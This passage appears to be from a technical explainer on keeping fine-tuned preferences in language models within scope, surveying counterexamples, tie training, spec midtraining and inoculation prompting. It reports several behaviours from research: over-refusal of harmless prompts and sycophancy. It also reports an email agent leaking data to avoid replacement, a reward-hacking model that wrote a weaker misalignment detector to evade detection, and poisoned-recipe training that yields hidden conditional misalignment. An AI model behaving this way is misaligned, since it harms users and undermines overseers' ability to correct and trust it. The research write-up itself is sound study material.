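The entropy calculation does not determine which part of the context the model will use. With unmatched counterexamples, "use a package if the prompt mentions customers" might bring the loss to zero just as the intended rule does. Matched pairs penalise such shortcuts. A rule that relies only on what the two prompts share must give the same probabilities to the answers in both, and since the right answers are opposite, its loss averages at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the pair. This bound holds for any number of pairs, but with very few, the total loss may be too small to keep the model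 from learning an easier rule, or the model may memorise the pairs individually.

### Poisonous fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows how far a close contrast can confine a behaviour, in this case a bad one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The dangerous and safe recipes had the same format, and users asked for them in the same way.

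The researchers then put the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment to the models, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. They collected 100 answers to each. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On three sea-related questions that the researchers singled out, it did:

| Sea-related question | Misaligned answers |
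|---|---|
| The user is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| The user wants to make a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| The user asks for historical guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the contrast had confined the bad behaviour to a wider area than the one in the data. GPT-4.1 confined it less well and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. In both models, misalignment became more common as the share of poisonous recipes grew.

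Much of this comes from the training data, which contained safe recipes without fish but no safe recipes with fish and no harmless conversations about the sea. "Poison the fish dishes" and "do harm when the sea comes up" therefore fitted the data equally well. The coding assistant would have a similar gap if its training set had plenty of Python requests on both sides but no JavaScript requests and no general questions about software. The developer should add cases just outside the scope on every side, including the same request in another language and a student's question about how packages work.

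Dubiński and colleagues also tested other ways of suppressing misalignment, and prompts that resembled the training data brought it back in those experiments too.

### Counterexamples protect their own neighbourhood

The fish data contained a contrast but left part of the boundary unspecified. For *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a dataset with no contrast. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The assistant therefore agreed every time, just as the coding assistant's sample answers always used the standard library.

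The training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which the data did not include. It also made the model sycophantic. The researchers first checked that the model knew the right answer when asked directly, then counted how often it confirmed a wrong answer from the user. The rate rose for GCDs and other mathematics, and rose less for capital cities and medical advice. Nothing in the data was harmful, and agreeing with a correct user is good behaviour, so this result resembles the coding assistant's case more than the poisoned recipes do.

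Azarbal and colleagues then added examples in which the assistant corrected a mistaken user, while comparing seven mitigation methods. When they varied the subject of the corrections, only corrections about GCDs, not those about more distant subjects, reduced agreement with wrong GCDs. The evidence is from one small model, and the sycophancy results varied widely between training runs.

The researchers studied the same pattern in a toy task with arbitrary labels, where no answer was good or bad in itself. The model, Gemma2-2b-it, learned to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word. The triggers came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. After this first stage, the model named the right colour every time, even for new points and triggers.

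The researchers next trained it to give different colours for positive emotions only, using nine new trigger words with 20 points each. The model learned the change, and its accuracy on all the other categories dropped to zero. To repair this, they repeated the training with some examples of the original rule mixed in:

- One trigger from another category, with 20 points, mostly protected only that trigger. Random strings were the exception, since a single string restored much of the accuracy on other strings.
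- With five triggers from one category, accuracy rose within that category. For objects, foods, actions and animals, the gains also spread to other categories once there were enough triggers.
- Negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Accuracy rose slowly even within the category, and the gains rarely spread.

Negative emotions are the closest in meaning to the category that had changed, and random strings are the furthest. The comparison with random strings is imperfect because their original colours followed a different rule from the other categories, which may have helped the model keep random strings separate. Negative emotions followed the same rule as objects and animals, so the difference in rules can't explain why they were harder to protect.

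A rough calculation suggests why closeness has this double effect. The gradient of an answer lists how much each model weight affects the log of that answer's probability. After a small training step on one prompt, the log-probability of an answer to another prompt changes by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two gradients (the sum of the products of their matching entries). If the gradients are similar, training that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. A counterexample therefore mainly protects prompts with gradients like its own, while the prompts most like the in-scope training data get pushed hardest in the wrong direction.

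So for the coding assistant, a hundred counterexamples about image processing would probably do little to change how it handles encryption requests. Requests to hash a file or generate a random token, for which the standard library is the right choice, closely resemble encryption requests. If the training data contain many of them, the developer should write the most counterexamples about encryption, using many different requests instead of rewording one.

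### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety training has provided the most practical experience with this problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then also refuse harmless ones that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal. This is spill-over from a behaviour that developers want within a certain scope, rather than from a bad one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that refusals of truly toxic and seemingly toxic prompts rise and fall together during safety training, and traces this to the large inner product of their gradients.

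Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested look-alike counterexamples as a remedy. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o would answer, which left 248 harmless look-alikes.

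They compared these with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. In each case, they took a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed and fine-tuned it on the harmful requests and one of the two harmless sets.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with 22,000 general examples | Trained with 248 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless prompts chosen to look harmful (the hard part of OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
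| Refuses ordinary user questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

On the prompts chosen to look harmful, the look-alikes cut spill-over from 83 percentage points to 42. Retention of the wanted refusals was still high, at 92%, measured against the model trained with general examples. The trade-off was worse with RL. Refusals on the same prompts fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 25.3%, a retention of 78%.

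The benefit depended heavily on how closely the look-alikes matched the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues made a looser set by letting GPT-4o drop one detail from each look-alike, so that the filing-cabinet request no longer said "legally". With this set, the model refused 54.6% of ordinary questions, compared with 21.1% for the close matches and 57.2% for the general examples. With a still looser set, it refused 60.3%. Small departures from the original wording removed almost all of the benefit, which is consistent with the findings of Azarbal and colleagues.

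The comparison probably overstates the benefit of look-alikes somewhat. A model that still refuses 96% of school maths problems after 22,000 ordinary examples suggests that the training gave refusals too much weight, and a better-balanced mixture might have done much better. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasive answers. Look-alikes reduced the spill-over considerably, but the model still refused 59% of the deliberately confusing prompts.

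### Tie training

Preference training can make a preference spread to the wrong prompts, as in the examples so far, but it can also teach a preference for the wrong feature of the answers. Standard-library solutions are often longer because they implement in full what a package does in one line. A model trained on DPO pairs that favour them might learn to prefer long answers and then write more on every subject.

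Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this process and propose a remedy called tie training. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. In their analysis, the model's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, so DPO amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers.

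With one causal feature and one spurious feature, the weight that training adds to the spurious one is approximately

w = (2/β) × (C·m − K·M) / (C·S − K²)

Here M and m are the average differences between the chosen and the rejected answer in the causal and the spurious feature. C and S are the averages of the squares of those differences, K is the average of their product, and β is the scale in the DPO loss. The numerator shows two routes by which the model can learn the spurious feature:

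- **Mean bias.** If the chosen answers are longer on average, m is not zero and the model begins to favour length from the first training step.
- **Correlation leakage.** Even if the lengths balance on average, the length difference may vary with a real difference in quality, for example because careful error handling takes more lines. K is then not zero, and some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on length.

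Moya and colleagues prove that w is "generically" nonzero when either condition holds, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms happen to cancel. The terms cancel if annotators judge only the causal features and make errors in exactly the pattern that the DPO loss assumes. With unlimited data, training would then put no new weight on length, but real annotators are unlikely to match that pattern precisely.

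Their second result splits the error after deployment into two parts. One comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the developer collects more data. The other comes from a change in how the spurious features relate to quality, and it remains no matter how much data is collected from the original source. A developer who gathers another million requests suited to the standard library would therefore still have the second kind of error.

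The remedy is to add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and to choose the winner of each pair at random. If d is the difference between the model's scaled scores for the two answers, the average loss over both possible labels is

½[−ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d)]

This is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69 nats, and rises to 1.13 nats at d = 2. Since the answers differ only in spurious features, d can reach zero only if the weight on those features falls. The ties don't affect the causal weights.

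Moya and colleagues also prove how much the weight shrinks in a simple case. Let t be the share of ties in the training set, and let r be the variance of the spurious differences in the ties divided by their mean square in the ordinary pairs. Training with ties multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

(1 − t) / (1 − t + t·r)

If r is 5, the weights shrink to at most 64% of their former size when 10% of the comparisons are ties, and to at most 32% when 30% are. Ties between answers with large spurious differences are therefore more useful than ties between near-identical answers.

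The proofs assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the scores only slightly. The results about error after deployment also require bounded features and weights, and a deployment setting not too different from training. The result on ties requires an additional regularity condition. Language models do not strictly satisfy these assumptions, so the researchers also ran experiments. When the spurious correlations were reversed, a small neural network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training set.

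In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and certain amenities determined which was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other details were irrelevant, but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The researchers tested the trained models on three kinds of hotel pairs, with 2,000 pairs of each kind.

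| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties that differ strongly in the spurious details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Tie training did not reduce accuracy on familiar cases, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost on reversed ones. The tie-trained models saw more data, but the training in the last row used the same number of ties and improved accuracy on reversed cases less, so extra data cannot explain the whole gain. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy on reversed cases by 11.4 points, about half the improvement from 50% ties.

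True ties are hard to find. If length sways a reviewer's judgement, some of the pairs they call equal will contain a longer, slightly worse answer, and random labels will not correct that error. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties automatically and at scale is an open problem. They reply that the ties need not be exact, because a pair with a small difference in quality and a large spurious difference has nearly the same effect, and their neural-network and hotel experiments used near-ties. A developer who suspects a particular feature can also make ties directly, for example by lengthening an answer without changing its content. Tie training can't make a model more discerning than whoever judges the ties, but it can still help if careful reviewers judge a few thousand ties and quicker, less reliable ones label the rest of the data.

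For the coding assistant, randomly labelling the wrong pairs would erase the instilled preference. Within the preference's scope, the standard library should win when a package is equally good, so the standard-library answer is always the chosen one in those pairs. Random labels are suitable for equally good short and long solutions that use the same module, where they discourage a general preference for long answers. They are also suitable for equally good answers outside the scope, such as a built-in function and a package in a JavaScript project, where they teach the model to have no preference because the developer doesn't want one there.

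### Teaching the reason for the preference

Counterexamples have to cover each kind of exception, and a developer will not think of them all. Developers can instead teach the model why a preference exists before training the preference itself, in the hope that the model will work out the exceptions. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tests this idea. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. The researchers train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They do this after the model's initial training on large amounts of text and before its fine-tuning on sample answers.

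Their clearest demonstration concerns a harmless preference for certain cheeses. They wrote two specs that listed the same favourites, but one explained them by the value of affordable, accessible things and the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant said, for instance, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie.

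The two models generalised differently from the same fine-tuning data. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values more weakly. The result was an average over four training runs.

The method can therefore determine which of two rules a model learns when the sample answers fit both equally well, as they do for the coding assistant. But in the cheese experiment it made the preference spread further, to art and transport, which would count as spill-over if the developer had wanted a preference only about cheese. Similarly, documents that explain the standard-library preference only by the dangers of packages might make the assistant avoid packages in JavaScript too. The documents would also need to explain the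 preference's limits, for example that the aim is reliable software and that a home-made cipher is less reliable than a well-reviewed package. Li and colleagues did not test whether such documents can keep an ordinary preference within a scope.

In their other experiments, a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data. The spec explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

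| Model | Harmful actions without the method | Fine-tuning on sample answers with written reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges, yet the improvement carried over to a test involving long tasks with tools. The advantage may not last with more fine-tuning data, however. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 examples, sample answers with written reasoning did about as well on Qwen3-32B without the spec documents.

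Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two expanded versions, one that added the reasons for each rule and one that split each rule into many detailed ones. Both expanded versions reduced harmful behaviour, but models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful action least often when the spec gave reasons. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. By analogy, a coding spec that gives reasons might prevent an assistant from using "avoid dependencies" to defend a home-made cipher, though nobody has tested this.

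The stage at which the developer applies the method may also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, training on the documents normally comes before the model has learned to act as a chat assistant, but the email-agent experiments started from finished chat models. The coding assistant's developer would probably also start from a finished model, so the cheese result, which comes from the usual order, may not carry over fully.

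## Inoculation prompting, which ties the behaviour to an instruction

Counterexamples take work to write and mainly protect requests that resemble them. *Inoculation prompting* instead changes the training prompts and keeps the answers the same. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Two groups worked on the idea at the same time and gave their papers the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mostly trained small open models.

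### The procedure

For the coding assistant, the steps would be:

1. Name the unwanted part of the behaviour, here choosing the standard library when a package is clearly better. The developer has to know about it before training.
2. Write several instructions that ask for it and try each one on the starting model. Keep one that greatly increases the unwanted behaviour and changes the wanted behaviour as little as possible.
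3. Add the instruction to the training prompts and leave the answers unchanged.
4. Train as usual.
5. Remove the instruction and run the in-scope, spill-over and clear-loss tests without it.

The instruction can go in the system prompt, where Tan and colleagues put it, or in the user's message. Wichers and colleagues chose the user's message because it reduced capability less in early trials. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version that picks the instruction for each example at random from a bank of three. This version computes the loss on both the prompt and the answer, which suppressed accompanying traits more strongly. A developer who wants to keep one of those traits should probably compute the loss on the answer only.

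In DPO, the instruction goes into the prompt that the chosen and rejected answers share. For RL, Wichers and colleagues outline a version in which the model answers the ordinary prompt and is then trained as if that answer were a response to the prompt with the instruction added.

### What to ask for when part of the preference is wanted

A developer who wants no reward hacking at all can name the whole behaviour in the instruction, but the coding assistant's developer wants to keep most of the preference and so must word the instruction more carefully. "Always use the standard library" describes everything the training answers do. The starting model could already follow that instruction, so training would teach it almost nothing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* identifies this flaw in some inoculation experiments. An instruction that fully describes the training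 answers blocks learning in general, which looks like success if the tests cover only the unwanted behaviour.

The developer could instead ask only for the excessive behaviour, with an instruction such as "Use the standard library even where a package is clearly better." This works most naturally when some of the training answers are clearly worse for avoiding a package, such as home-made ciphers that slipped into the data. The developer adds the instruction to those examples and leaves the requests about dates and files unchanged.

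Tan and colleagues tested this arrangement with harmless behaviour by training GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered new prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French.

If the developer can find all the home-made ciphers, correcting or deleting them is simpler. Inoculation is more useful when the developer can describe the fault but can't find every instance. The instruction then has to go on all the examples, including the good ones, and the model may lose some of the preference the developer wants.

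The other option is to keep using the instruction as a switch. The developer trains the preference under "Prefer Python's standard library" and puts the same sentence in the system prompt of every product that should have the preference. This suits a preference that some customers want and others don't. It doesn't solve the encryption problem, because the switch stays on whatever the user asks. The assistant would still need counterexamples to handle encryption correctly.

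### Why asking for a behaviour can keep a model from learning it

Both groups give the same explanation. If an instruction already produces the behaviour, the training answers are less surprising to the model, so there is less pressure to change how it behaves under every prompt.

In the log-odds model from earlier, the loss on an answer that uses the standard library is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the preference *a* is −(1 − p). Training therefore increases *a* in proportion to 1 − p, the probability the model still gives to the other answer. If the starting model chooses the library 50% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the size of the initial slope from 0.5 to 0.05.

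*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends this to preference optimisation. Let A be the amount by which the instruction raises the starting model's log-probability for an answer. Training under the instruction has to account only for the reward minus βA, where β is the scale from the DPO loss. In a DPO pair, only the difference in A between the two answers matters. An instruction to write tidy code might raise both answers' log-probabilities equally, in which case it would have no inoculating effect.

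Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the outcome:

change without the instruction = k × (level that training rewards − level that the instruction already produces)

A developer can measure the second level on the starting model, before any training. The constant k describes how fully a change learned under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. The table applies the formula to in-scope requests with k = 1, assuming plain training would raise the rate from 50% to 88%. The rates under each instruction are invented.

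| Instruction in training | Starting model's in-scope rate under the instruction | Rate after training, without the instruction | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Asks for the excess and barely affects ties | 55% | 83% | 87% |
| Asks for the excess but also settles most ties | 80% | 58% | 21% |
| "Always use the standard library" | 88% | 50% | 0% |

The third row describes a real danger for the coding assistant. A model told to use the standard library even where it is worse will probably also use it where the options are equal, so the instruction could inoculate against the preference the developer wants. The developer can check for this by running the in-scope prompts on the starting model with the instruction added.

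Wichers and colleagues saw a similar overlap in an experiment on harmless styles. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 answers that each showed two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, a model trained with an instruction to be brief still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced some of the wanted empathy. Across 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was consistently close to 1, though a little lower for large changes.

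### Capitals, insecure code and odd tastes

In their clearest demonstration, Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, so that these two harmless traits always occurred together. A model trained on these answers without an added instruction showed both traits, even on unrelated prompts. The researchers then trained one copy with an instruction that asked for Spanish and another with an instruction that asked for capitals.

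The copy of GPT-4.1 trained with the Spanish instruction almost never answered in Spanish. It still often used capitals, though less often than without inoculation. The copy trained with the capitals instruction wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples and two slightly different test prompts.

| Trait to keep | Instruction in training | Answers with only that trait, under "You are a helpful assistant" | The same, with "Be concise" added |
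|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Neutral | 1% | 2% |
| Capitals | Asks for Spanish | 35% | 75% |
| Spanish | Neutral | 3% | 0% |
| Spanish | Asks for capitals | 100% | 96% |

After inoculation against capitals, the model still answered in Spanish almost every time, but after inoculation against Spanish, it used capitals in only some of its answers. Adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled that share, so a developer should measure how often the model shows the wanted trait under several ordinary prompts.

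Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and the unpopular tastes that Woodruff had used. They trained three copies of GPT-4.1 per condition and sampled 100 answers to each of the eight standard questions. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the misalignment from all three datasets. The models kept the narrow behaviour without the instruction. Those trained on insecure code still wrote it, and those trained on unpopular tastes still expressed them far more often than before training.

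The result on tastes is the closest of these to the coding assistant's case, since the assistant's developer also wants to keep an instilled preference and prevent its side effects. But the side effect in that study was malice, which is easy to tell apart from a fondness for out-of-tune recorders, whereas the coding assistant's fault is that it shows the same preference in the wrong place.

Inoculation was less effective on a different dataset. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that made them identify as Hitler. Inoculation largely prevented this, but reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that some prompts can still elicit two inoculated behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

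The instruction has to describe the behaviour accurately. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared two nearly identical instructions about a model that writes code. The one mentioning that its code often has a subtle error worked, but the one saying only that users often ask for code did not. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a secret marker appeared in the prompt. The plain "malicious, evil" instruction did little there, but one that described malice "only when an unusual token" appeared worked well, even without specifying the token.

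By the same reasoning, the coding assistant's instruction should say when the fault occurs, so "even where a package is clearly better" is more accurate than "avoid packages". No one has tested either wording.

### Four kinds of flawed training data

Wichers and colleagues wanted models to learn a skill from data that also demonstrated a fault. They tried several instructions in each of four settings and ran nearly every condition at least five times.

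| Skill and fault | Main result | Correlation between how strongly instructions produced the fault and how well they inoculated |
|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems; writing code that passes only the visible test | In Qwen-2-7B, two of four instructions gave more correct solutions than the starting model, though every training answer was a hack | 0.57, in a second model, Mixtral |
| Scoring restaurant reviews; giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern | 0.90 |
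| Finding greatest common divisors; agreeing with users who are wrong | Most instructions that called the user's answer correct reduced the agreement, usually at a small cost in skill | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive Reddit replies; harassing people | Four of five instructions reduced harassment more than a request for politeness at test time did | 0.69 |

The restaurant review and divisor settings resemble an ordinary preference more than the other two do. The review data contain nothing harmful, but reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores in training and lower ones in the test. A coding assistant that has learned "everyday Python means the standard library" has picked up the same sort of pattern.

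The correlations support the explanation based on surprise and give developers a way to choose an instruction with little compute. They can try twenty candidates on the starting model and train with the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. On the review data, instructions that mentioned shoe size or food instead of ambiance were much less effective.

The selection method sometimes fails. Three instructions made the starting model agree with wrong divisors very often but still inoculated poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", though they differ by only one word. With Qwen-2-7B, none of the instructions produced any reward hacking before training, yet some inoculated well. Wichers and colleagues say this is because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. That explains why the selection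 test failed, but not why an instruction the model could not follow made the training answers less surprising to it.

Models that follow instructions can still refuse harmful ones. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for bad medical advice often failed to produce it, perhaps for this reason. Refusal should be less of a problem when inoculating an ordinary preference, since hardly any model will refuse to use the standard library.

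Inoculation prompting made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary tests on the coding and Reddit data suggested that longer training weakened the protection, possibly because the model's understanding of the instruction changed. Adding instructions to data without the fault caused no significant loss of skill in any setting, but it reduced the Reddit model's ability to follow other instructions.

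### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

Neither group tested inoculation in RL, where a model produces its own training answers and may discover faults that no developer has listed. Anthropic has tried it against reward hacking. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that had become misaligned and, in one case, wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming. Anthropic then changed the system prompt during training to explicitly allow reward hacking.

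The finding in the article's title fits the surprise explanation. If a prompt strictly forbids cheating and the model is rewarded for cheating anyway, each rewarded answer is more surprising and also teaches disobedience. The same answer implies much less about how the model should behave elsewhere if the prompt allows cheating. This is an interpretation, and it concerns bad behaviour. The equivalent for the coding assistant would be to state in the RL prompt that avoiding packages is acceptable here, even if quality drops somewhat.

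### The conditionalisation objection

All these experiments add an instruction during training and remove it for the test. Any fixed text in the training prompts could have a similar effect, whatever it asks for, because the model may learn to show a behaviour only when that text is present. This is an example of *conditionalisation*, in which a model learns a behaviour only for prompts that share some feature of the training prompts. Conditionalisation affects both wanted and unwanted traits, whereas inoculation should affect only the trait the instruction names. Part of the measured success may therefore come from the mismatch between training and test prompts.

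*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines this in seven setups adapted from the two original papers. The researchers compared ordinary inoculation instructions with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If an irrelevant sentence also suppresses the unwanted trait, reduced surprise can't be the reason. They also replaced the single fixed instruction with many rewordings (thousands in the larger datasets) so the model had no constant text to rely on.

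The table gives the researchers' own ratings of how strongly each effect appeared.

| Setup | Irrelevant sentences suppress some traits | The fixed instruction weakens the wanted trait too | Rewording restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the traits spread further | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
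| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking on harmless tasks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hard-coded programming answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic, persuasive Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The first two setups involve harmless traits. In the next three, the "wanted" trait is the narrow bad behaviour in the data, and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment.

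Rewording worked best on the pairs of styles. A single fixed instruction suppressed both traits, while thousands of rewordings restored most of the wanted trait and increased the unwanted one only slightly. In most other setups, the unwanted trait also came back. Rewording eliminated the reduction in misalignment with insecure code, and most of it with reward hacking. Rewording therefore usually retains more of the wanted trait but lets more of the unwanted one spill over. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead gives the clean training examples different prompts of their own.

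Even switching between two bland prompts reduced misalignment. The researchers measured significantly less of it when they trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than when they used the same prompt for both stages. They also note that changing the system prompt's wording leaves some features constant. If every training example has a system prompt, the markers around it can still tie the behaviour to the presence of one.

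The results on styles seem to contradict those of Wichers and colleagues, who found that nearly all of a wanted style survived. The amount of training may explain the difference, though the models also differed. The later study used about 10,000 examples instead of 1,700, and in its setup the suppression from irrelevant sentences increased with dataset size. A developer who tries the method on a small sample could therefore find excellent retention and then lose much of it in the full run.

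Conditionalisation can't explain everything, though. The two nearly identical instructions about writing code were both fixed texts, yet only the one that described the fault prevented misalignment. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this with harmless behaviour. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." As Bob, it continued to speak Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, so that the model did not already associate Alice with German, the same prompt did not stop German from spreading to Bob. A similar test with capitals instead of German gave a weaker effect, and the first stage may have helped just by teaching the model to change language with the name.

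*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* concludes that when inoculation works well, its effect is mainly genuine, and that the earlier results point in the right direction. The study could not determine how much of the effect is due to conditionalisation, which seems to depend strongly on the setup. Each data point came from a single training run, and the models were weaker than GPT-4.1, so small differences between conditions mean little.

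Irrelevant sentences often reduced misalignment more than they reduced the narrow behaviour. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that conditionalisation may first weaken traits that are only a by-product of the training data. If this also holds for ordinary preferences, any fixed sentence might reduce the coding assistant's avoidance of dependencies in JavaScript while mostly preserving its habits in Python. The developer can test this by training one extra copy on the same examples, with the sentence about Venus in place of the instruction. If spill-over falls by as much in that copy, the wording of the instruction made no difference.

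### Confinement without good examples

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether a model can tie bad behaviour to a prompt without also seeing contrasting examples that lack the prompt. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice alone. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every answer did so.

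Training on the medical data without tags made the models give misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. The table shows the rates for models trained with tags. The first figure in each cell is for test prompts without the tag instruction, and the second is for prompts with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Sports advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 2.5% / 25.0% | 16.3% / 40.0% |
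| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.3% / 8.8% | 13.8% / 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 2.5% / 26.3% | 6.3% / 32.5% |

Adding good medical advice without tags barely changed the medical results, with rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the tag instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. The tag instruction asks for nothing harmful, so it could hardly have made the harmful advice less surprising. The effect is therefore nearly pure conditionalisation, and it was strong enough to hide almost all the misalignment that the medical data caused.

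The design may exaggerate the effect. Tags appeared in the prompts and also enclosed every training answer, so an answer without tags differed from the training answers from its first word. Saxena argues that the models learned the meaning of the instruction and not just its form, because reworded versions still brought back about half of the misalignment. All training used LoRA, which changes a model through a small set of added weights, and Saxena leaves open whether full fine-tuning would give the same result.

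Confinement was much weaker for financial advice. Saxena's explanation is that ideas such as risk and return occur throughout general knowledge, while sports advice is a more separate subject. The experiment did not test this explanation, since the datasets also differed in other ways. If Saxena is right, a preference about Python's standard library may also appear when the fixed prompt is absent, because it bears on nearly every programming question.

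These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to turn a behaviour on and off, because a fixed prompt can confine much of the behaviour without any contrasting data. But whether the behaviour appears then depends on the prompt, not on the merits of the options. A coding assistant trained this way might rarely avoid packages without the prompt and still write its own cipher when the prompt is present.

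### Why the Nerdy prompt did not contain the goblins

OpenAI's Nerdy prompt switched on the model's references to goblins, but they also spread to responses without the prompt. This seems to count against the idea that training a behaviour under a prompt confines it to that prompt.

One possible explanation, which OpenAI has not established, is that the prompt asked for playfulness but not creatures. If the model already wrote playfully under the prompt, rewarding playfulness would have changed it little. But the prompt would not have made frequent mentions of goblins any less surprising, so rewarding them could still alter the model's general behaviour.

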